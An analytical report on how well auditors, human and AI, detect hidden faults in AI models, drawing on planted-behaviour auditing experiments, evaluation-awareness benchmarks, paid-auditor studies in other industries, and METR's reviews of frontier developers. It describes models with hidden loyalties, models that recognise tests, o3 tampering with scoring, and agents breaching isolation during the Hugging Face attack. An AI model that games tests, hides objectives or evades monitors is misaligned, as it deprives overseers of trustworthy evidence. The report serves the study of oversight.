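Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The auditor could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

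| What the auditor could use | Type of access | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the user's place | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose first words the auditor chooses | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

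In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor used the same three techniques without this help, it succeeded in only about 35% of attempts, no more than with chat alone. The auditor had the same access in both cases, so to estimate d, an audience needs to know both what access the auditor had and how well it used that access. The three techniques need more than an ordinary chat window, so a developer could also rule them out without mentioning access to weights.

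The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly not to confess. The "honesty" tool in the table was the most harmful, because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

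Auditors also failed to use some helpful clues. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one white-box tool identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Taylor and colleagues' human auditors made a similar mistake when they disregarded the probe results on Cedar. Both cases suggest that white-box access raises d by less than the information inside the model would allow, at least until auditors learn to interpret that information.

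The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. An auditor that did well on one set of test models could therefore do much worse on a developer's real model.

### Knowing where to look

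Black-box auditors can do very well on small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 flawed copies. In one kind of flaw, a known risk factor appeared to protect patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies (96%), although its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. Access to the weights of two models hardly improved its description of how they worked.

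These models had only 25 inputs, and the auditor knew them all, so it could map almost everything the models did. That isn't feasible for a model that accepts any text. The auditor also reported about 11 problems per audit that Liu and Yang could test against a check they had set in advance, and 60% of these failed. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor that reports problems in every model, flawed or not, provides little information until someone verifies the reports.

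Lamerton and Roger found almost the opposite with language models that had a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. They gave auditors different amounts of prior knowledge and tried five black-box techniques, collecting 30 replies for each technique on each model. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, some knew that models can have secret loyalties, and some also knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. None of the roughly 3,150 replies in these conditions, across seven models, revealed the loyalty. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of replies.

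That 17% is a share of replies, so it isn't d. An auditor who collected 30 replies at that rate would almost certainly see the loyalty at least once. Suspecting the right person is harder, and auditors who try many names will get false positives. When the researchers told auditors everything except the correct name and gave them the name of one of four other politicians instead, 4% to 8% of replies still looked loyal, compared with 18% for the correct name.

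An auditor with the training data could take a more direct approach. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read samples of the data and rate how concerning they were. This identified the harmful examples even when they were a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share fell. The result is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need information about how a developer trained its model. It also suggests that a developer who offers the weights but not the data may be withholding the more useful of the two.

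### Whether looking inside the model helps

Goyal and colleagues studied access, data and computing power together, using small neural networks as simulated auditors. The levels of access ranged from a model's answers, to its probabilities or raw scores, to increasing numbers of its internal layers. The value of access depended on the task.

When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access did. When it had to detect a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, success depended on how much access it had. In detecting lies by four language models, most of the benefit came from seeing the first internal layer, and further layers added little. When the auditor hadn't been trained on the kind of lie being told, more access sometimes didn't improve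 detection or even made it worse.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers and auditors could sometimes substitute one resource for another, for example by allowing more queries in place of deeper access. That seems reasonable for a fairness audit but risky if the developer might be cheating. Their simulated auditors also learned from labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which an auditor of a new frontier model may not have.

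White-box methods sometimes find things that a model's outputs don't show. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in models that had looked nearly unbiased in a black-box test, and a second kind of black-box test supported the finding. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal a secret about gender while its activations contained strong signals of the answer. But the auditors in that study were told something about the secret beforehand to make guessing it feasible.

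The experiments support some parts of Casper and colleagues' argument better than others. Black-box auditors miss narrow hidden behaviours, fine-tuning brings out concealed capabilities, and auditors can find things in training data that conversations with the model don't reveal. The evidence is mixed on whether auditors can learn more by studying a model's internal mechanisms. The claim that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits is too broad for small models with a few known inputs, but it holds up better for language models.

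### Models that recognise a test

White-box access could become more valuable as models get better at *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues as the first systematic measurement of this ability. Needham and colleagues asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test.

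The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. In Needham and colleagues' study, the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to work through a task.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each company's family, the newest model did best:

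| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The newest models here are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. More recent ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, may well score higher. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that awareness of being tested rose steadily with size across 15 openly available models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model shares its developer's aims.

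A rough calculation shows how this could lower d. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of relevant situations that it thinks are real and in none that it thinks are tests. An auditor runs 60 independent tests and needs to see one failure. Suppose also that the model's ratings follow bell curves of equal width, and that its threshold for treating a situation as a test leads it to mistake 10% of real use for tests.

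| AUROC | Tests the model recognises | Auditor's detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10% | 94% |
| 0.76 | 39% | 84% |
| 0.89 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 36% |

This calculation is pessimistic because Li and colleagues asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. They didn't measure how often models consider this on their own, or whether models that do so behave differently. Awareness can also cause false alarms, because a model may behave worse in a simulation if it thinks its actions there have no consequences.

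The problem is worst for black-box auditors, who see only the model's behaviour. If the model behaves well, they can't tell whether it is safe or has recognised the test. Its written reasoning may help, if the developer shares it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But models that don't reason in writing mention it less than 1% of the time and may still be aware of it, so auditors can't conclude much when a model doesn't mention being tested.

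Auditors with white-box access can also examine a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in the activations of all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered safety-relevant behaviour by changing the activations linked to evaluation awareness. An auditor could check this way whether a model still behaves well when it is less likely to think it is being tested. An auditor with organisational access could avoid some of the problem by reading logs of real use.

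### Whether any study gives a usable detection rate

None of these experiments gives a value of d that an audience could apply to an audit of a frontier developer. Taylor and colleagues say this about their own game, which had ten models, including the practice round, and one auditing team. AuditBench has many more attempts, but one AI auditor made them all, and the main results come from models built on a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

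It isn't clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can leave readable traces in a model, which would help auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to fool auditors may be harder to catch than one that picked up the same fault by accident. It is also unclear how the results would change with newer models. Today's frontier models could probably hide a fault better than Llama 3.3, but today's AI auditors are also stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5.

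A bigger problem is that AuditBench's auditor knew there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the auditor never had to conclude that a model was fine, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. The value of an endorsement depends heavily on that rate. If d is 58%, the best result, and belief in the claim starts at 80%, an endorsement raises belief to about 90% if the auditor would wrongly reject 5% of true claims, but only to about 83% if it would wrongly reject half of them.

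Missing comparisons are a wider problem in the field. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's wishes, "lack hypotheses and control conditions". Without a control, an auditor can mistake a model that is following instructions for one that is scheming. More experiments need controls like Taylor and colleagues' honest models and Liu and Yang's eight clean ones.

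If a developer claims that its language model has no narrow hidden loyalty, and the auditor had only black-box access and no particular suspicion, Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the auditor's chance of detecting such a loyalty was close to zero. For a claim of low capability, an auditor who fine-tuned the model on the relevant task deserves more confidence than one who only varied the prompts, though how much more is unknown.

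Developers could help measure d directly by including models with planted faults, along with clean ones, among those they send to outside auditors, without saying which are which. The auditors would have to agree to such checks in advance, and someone independent would have to choose the faults, since a developer could pick easy ones to make its auditors look good.

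## Field evidence on paid auditors in other industries

Unlike the auditors in those experiments, most auditors in other industries have a client to please, and economists have measured how this affects what they report. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where a second team repeated the auditors' measurements.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, for about a day each, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. On paper the safeguards were strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification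 for an inaccurate report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator. Before the trial, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants under the usual arrangement paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost around 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

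The trial covered all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed system and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
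- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this type themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

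Late in the second year the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Audit results under the usual arrangement were largely made up. Auditors reported that 7% of chimney readings for fine particles were above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

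Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual arrangement falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80%. The table works out what this meant for someone reading the reports, assuming that auditors' errors all ran in the plants' favour:

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, by repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
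| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was true | 66% | 92% |

The share of false claims that auditors caught and reported, d(1 − s) in the earlier notation, rose from about 35% to about 86%. The auditors had the same access to the plants throughout, and only their incentives and the resulting effort changed.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed group than at one outside it. So the improvement came from changes in how the same firms reported, not from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. This gives people who rely on AI audits a reason to ask about the terms of a particular audit even when they trust the auditor.

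### What happened to the pollution

Around six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The environmental gain is real, but the result is less solid than the one about reporting. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings would roughly halve the estimated effect.

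The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but many of them stayed over the limit, and plants closer to it changed little. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off power or water in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. A truthful audit of an AI developer would presumably also have little effect if nobody was ready to delay a release over it.

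About 30% of the plants filed no audit each year, and the results suggest that under the usual arrangement these may have included especially dirty plants. The reform did not raise the filing rate.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial can't show how much each part of the package mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. For instance, if a central fund paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, lenient auditors would still get more work.

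Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonuses mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The other group showed no such jump, so the bonuses probably caused it unless something else changed for the reformed plants at the same time. Weaker evidence, also from outside that comparison, suggests that repeat measurements mattered too. Auditors who had recently had a reading unexpectedly rechecked at one of their ordinary plants reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

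Higher pay is the part of the reform least likely to have worked by itself. The same audit firms kept under-reporting at their other plants while earning more at the reformed ones, so the extra income didn't make them honest in general. Duflo and colleagues argue that without checks, auditors would have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. Their argument rests on economic reasoning and earlier studies, because no group in the trial received higher pay alone.

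The 80% figure is therefore not evidence for adopting just one piece of the Gujarat reform for AI, such as a neutral fund to pay auditors. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Competition between inspectors

No one has run a comparable trial on whether competition makes auditors lenient, but Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the question in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using observational data from 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 private garages and other facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, but facilities could still attract customers by passing their cars. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year, and repeat customers brought repair work worth far more than the test fee.

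Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to passing one more car in every 100 that should fail. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Competition explains only part of the leniency, however. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed.

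The obvious objection is that areas with many garages might simply have cleaner cars. Controlling for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood left the effect at about 0.09 points. Three further comparisons make cheating the more likely explanation:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were close by.
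- Facilities in their first year of testing responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001 and vanished in newer ones. A facility could pass an older car with two of its diagnostic indicators not ready, but a newer one with only one, which made a common trick much harder.

The last comparison is the most useful for AI. The garages had the same incentives for old and new cars, and a tighter test procedure was apparently enough to stop competition from affecting the results. AI auditors have much more discretion than garages, for example over how hard to test a model and which answers count as dangerous. If they commit to these choices in writing before they start, they have less room to accommodate the developer later.

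Credit ratings are closer to AI audits, because a rating is a judgement about something uncertain. Moody's and S&P long dominated that market, and legislators and regulators called for more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that after a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival, the two older agencies' ratings went up, followed market yields less closely, and became worse at predicting defaults. Higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer, but ratings that predicted defaults less well gave investors less information either way.

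This fits the models of ratings inflation described earlier better than the hope that competition leads to full disclosure. But the timing of Fitch's growth was not random, and Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations. Monopoly isn't an obvious solution either. Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets should give auditors better incentives, but that in recent American history even very concentrated markets failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

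### Who pays, and who has been before

Many Western brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. They compared repeated audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

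| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
| --- | --- |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Unannounced visit | Slightly more, but possibly chance |

Audit teams with a better-trained member also reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

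The 8% effect in the factory study and the 80% effect in Gujarat measure different things. In Gujarat the whole system changed, including the checks on auditors, while in the factory study only the payer differed. The same firm did every audit, and the buyer nearly always decided who would pay. A factory that pays but can't pick its auditor has less leverage than a Gujarati plant did. The power to choose the auditor may therefore compromise audits more than the payment does, but neither study tests this directly.

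Short and colleagues also had no repeat measurements. They knew what auditors reported but not the actual conditions, so an extra violation could be important or trivial. Missing a serious violation can be deadly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only weeks earlier, under a standard that forbids both.

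The result for returning auditors is relevant to embedded evaluators, whose value depends on knowing a developer well. A 4% loss would be worth accepting if a second year inside a company helped an auditor find much more. But factory auditors visit only briefly, while evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may grow closer to them, and no one has measured how much that weakens their audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's business takes time to learn, which seems a sensible compromise for AI.

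### Two auditors who saw too little

In these studies auditors usually had the means to find the truth. In two European scandals the auditor relied on what the company showed it.

European law required the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a certifier. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system and design documents. PIP described an approved medical silicone in those documents but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial one. According to the record before the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

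Courts disagreed about how much the certifier was to blame. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim. In France, after several conflicting judgments, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done its job properly and that PIP had deceived it.

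An endorsement can thus meet the legal standard and still provide almost no evidence about the product. TÜV Rheinland's certificate was decent evidence that PIP had good documents, but patients and surgeons took it as evidence about the implants. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold might have exposed the fraud without anyone opening an implant.

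The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard said it held there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Another firm, KPMG, reported in April 2020 after a special audit that it couldn't verify much of the business behind Wirecard's profits. When the two Philippine banks were eventually asked, they said that the documents bearing their names were false.

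The Wirecard affair was, as EY said, an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors, but Germany's audit regulator still found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

EY had the right to ask, but its detection rate was low because it accepted evidence that had passed through the company it was checking. Reviews of AI developers' risk reports can have the same weakness. For a reviewer, the equivalent of telephoning the bank is taking records directly from the systems that produced them, instead of accepting extracts chosen by the developer.

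### What would count as a repeat measurement in AI

The Gujarat reform depended on a second team being able to put the same instrument in the same chimney a week or two later. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little, but over many readings honest errors tend to cancel out, while errors that favor the plant don't. The repeat readings made it possible to reward auditors for accuracy and to see afterwards that the reform had worked. Whether an AI audit can be checked in a similar way depends on the claim being audited.

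Safeguard tests come closest to measurements of chimney emissions, because others can repeat a successful attempt to get past a public model's filters. The main difficulty is that the developer may have changed the filters since the audit, so a later failure doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong.

A second team could rerun a dangerous-capability test if the developer keeps the tested version available and grants the same access again. But the result depends on how skilfully a team draws out what the model can do. Suppose the first team reports that a model solves 20 of 100 tasks and the second gets it to solve 35. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but dishonesty, laziness or lack of skill could. It would help for the second team to repeat the test twice, once following the first team's instructions exactly, to check that the first team reported what it saw, and once using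 its own methods, to check whether the first team looked hard enough. A lower score with its own methods wouldn't show whether the first team looked hard enough, because the first team's score already shows that the model can do better.

Repeating a test is a poor check on an AI model's behaviour if the model can recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic example. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that the cars carried devices that changed how they ran when they appeared to be undergoing a test, so other data were far more reliable than laboratory results. Any number of laboratories could have repeated the measurement and agreed on the wrong answer. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road is a random sample of logs from real use.

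A second auditor can check conduct inside the company by rereading logs and records, if the company has kept them unaltered and hands over more than a selection.

There is no repeat measurement for a claim about overall risk, such as "the risk of catastrophe from this model is very low". A catastrophe would more or less refute the claim, but people would expect years without one even if the risk were several times higher than claimed.

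Without a repeat measurement, nobody can pay auditors for accuracy or strike them off for inaccuracy, so two of the four parts of the Gujarat reform can't be used. Random assignment and central payment are still possible, and they remove auditors' reason to please the developer. But like the upfront fees discussed earlier, they don't reward careful work. A second team can still review the first team's evidence and reasoning, which would catch at least some carelessness.

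When a claim can't be tested, the auditor could be tested instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute for this in Gujarat. Where repeat measurements aren't available for AI, the person in charge could secretly plant faults. The results would show how reliably the auditor reports faults of that kind, but people relying on the audit would have to guess how well the results apply to other kinds.

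AI audits are too few for Gujarat's 20% recheck rate to be enough, even for claims that can be checked by repeating a measurement. An auditor who falsifies 20 readings in Gujarat has a 99% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an auditor who completes four audits of AI developers in a year has only a 59% chance of having any of them rechecked. The colleges' method of averaging over many readings wouldn't work with so few audits, so it would be more sensible to recheck part of every one.

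The recheckers would also need to be independent, which is harder in a field where most of the qualified people work for developers, or for auditors who compete for access to those developers. Better incentives can't make up for missing access. The Gujarat auditors could catch most violations once they had reason to, because they only had to measure properly. If an AI auditor's access lets it find only 20% of false claims, the same reform could at best make it report all the ones it finds.

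## What published audits of AI developers found, and with what access

Published audits of AI developers are seldom checked by a repeat measurement, so readers can't look up how often they were right. The nearest substitute is a case in which one auditor studied the same company twice with different access, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In September, after ten business days of testing a new model, METR reported moderate gains. In November, after eleven weeks with internal data, it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The results differed partly because deeper access exposed something the short test had missed, but also because METR addressed different questions in the two audits.

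### Short tests and reviews of documents

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, published in April 2025, is typical of the early audits. METR had little time before the release and ran the model with simple supporting software, but still caught o3 cheating on some tasks by tampering with the scoring. Finding no problems in such a brief test would have been much less informative.

Later that year METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. No test of a model could settle this claim. Anthropic gave METR its drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR welcomed the review as a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but said that its methods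 would not be reliable against a developer trying to manipulate the review. A review like this may therefore have a fair chance of detecting honest mistakes but a very low chance of detecting concealment.

Reviews can also change the document under review. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its opinions on two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second version, and promised a new review if the final wording differed in a way that affected its opinions. Publishing both opinions was useful because a reader who saw only the final report and a favourable verdict would not have known what METR thought of the earlier draft.

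Not all of METR's reviews of these documents have been favourable. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, meaning AI systems doing research and development on AI. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, an objection that became important in the autumn.

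In the updated version of the same review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and the survey itself. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Audits inside the companies

Three audits from 2026 went beyond testing a model or reading a report. The broadest was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report covered 16 February to 16 March and examined the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that operate inside a company without its control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore at least knows that the published argument is nearly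 complete.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published in August, examined a known failure rather than a safety claim, to establish what OpenAI's agents had done and why. After six days on site, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Readers can trust the counts more than the conclusion about motive, because the counts come fairly directly from logs. Judging motive required interpreting what the agents wrote, and METR had left much of that reading to AI.

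The third was a pilot that METR ran with Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pilot lasted three weeks, and METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used on or before 21 July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

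The pilot provided good evidence that the July version of OpenAI's monitoring was flawed, but in the autumn outsiders had only OpenAI's word about its replacement. The pilot's terms make this result easy to misread. A company can present such an audit as reassuring by saying that outsiders found weaknesses and the company fixed them, even though the auditors vouch only for the weaknesses and the developer alone vouches for the fixes.

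### Whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

If AI systems greatly accelerate AI development, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company has discussed in terms of a doubling of its pace. Anthropic and METR published five statements on the subject between August and November 2026.

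The first was Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In it, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

The next two came out on 22 September with a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) tried to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR had 10 business days of API access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of exercises in judging conceptual arguments. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate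 gains over an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, and no sudden jump. On long tasks, it saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Anthropic didn't pay METR for this work, but it did contribute to the wording. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. METR disclosed all this and warned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any threshold in its policies and had not assessed the model's alignment.

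Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reported that, by the company's internal measures, AI had not lastingly doubled Anthropic's pace of development, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), named METR as one of the outside evaluators that had tested the model and described the release as Anthropic's first since the company called for slowing the frontier.

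"Consistent with" was accurate, but it gave Anthropic's claim little support. A company's research could speed up by a factor of 2.2 while its model was still far from doing the research alone, so METR would probably have written much the same summary whether the claim was true or false. Suppose the chance of that summary was 95% if the claim was true, with a factor below 2, and 90% if the factor was somewhat above 2. Someone who believed the claim with 80% probability should then have moved to about 81%. The model may also have recognised it was being tested and held back, though METR's summary does not depend on assuming that it did.

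The last two statements appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

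On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the August document. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

| Statement | Evidence | Control of the text | Conclusion |
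| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, 14 August | Its own data to 15 July | Anthropic | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| METR on Opus 5.5, 22 September | 10 business days of API testing | METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, METR signed off | Moderate gains, full automation unlikely |
| Anthropic's system card, 22 September | Its own internal measures | Anthropic | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
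| METR's assessment, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | METR wrote, Anthropic could remove non-public information | Scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before |
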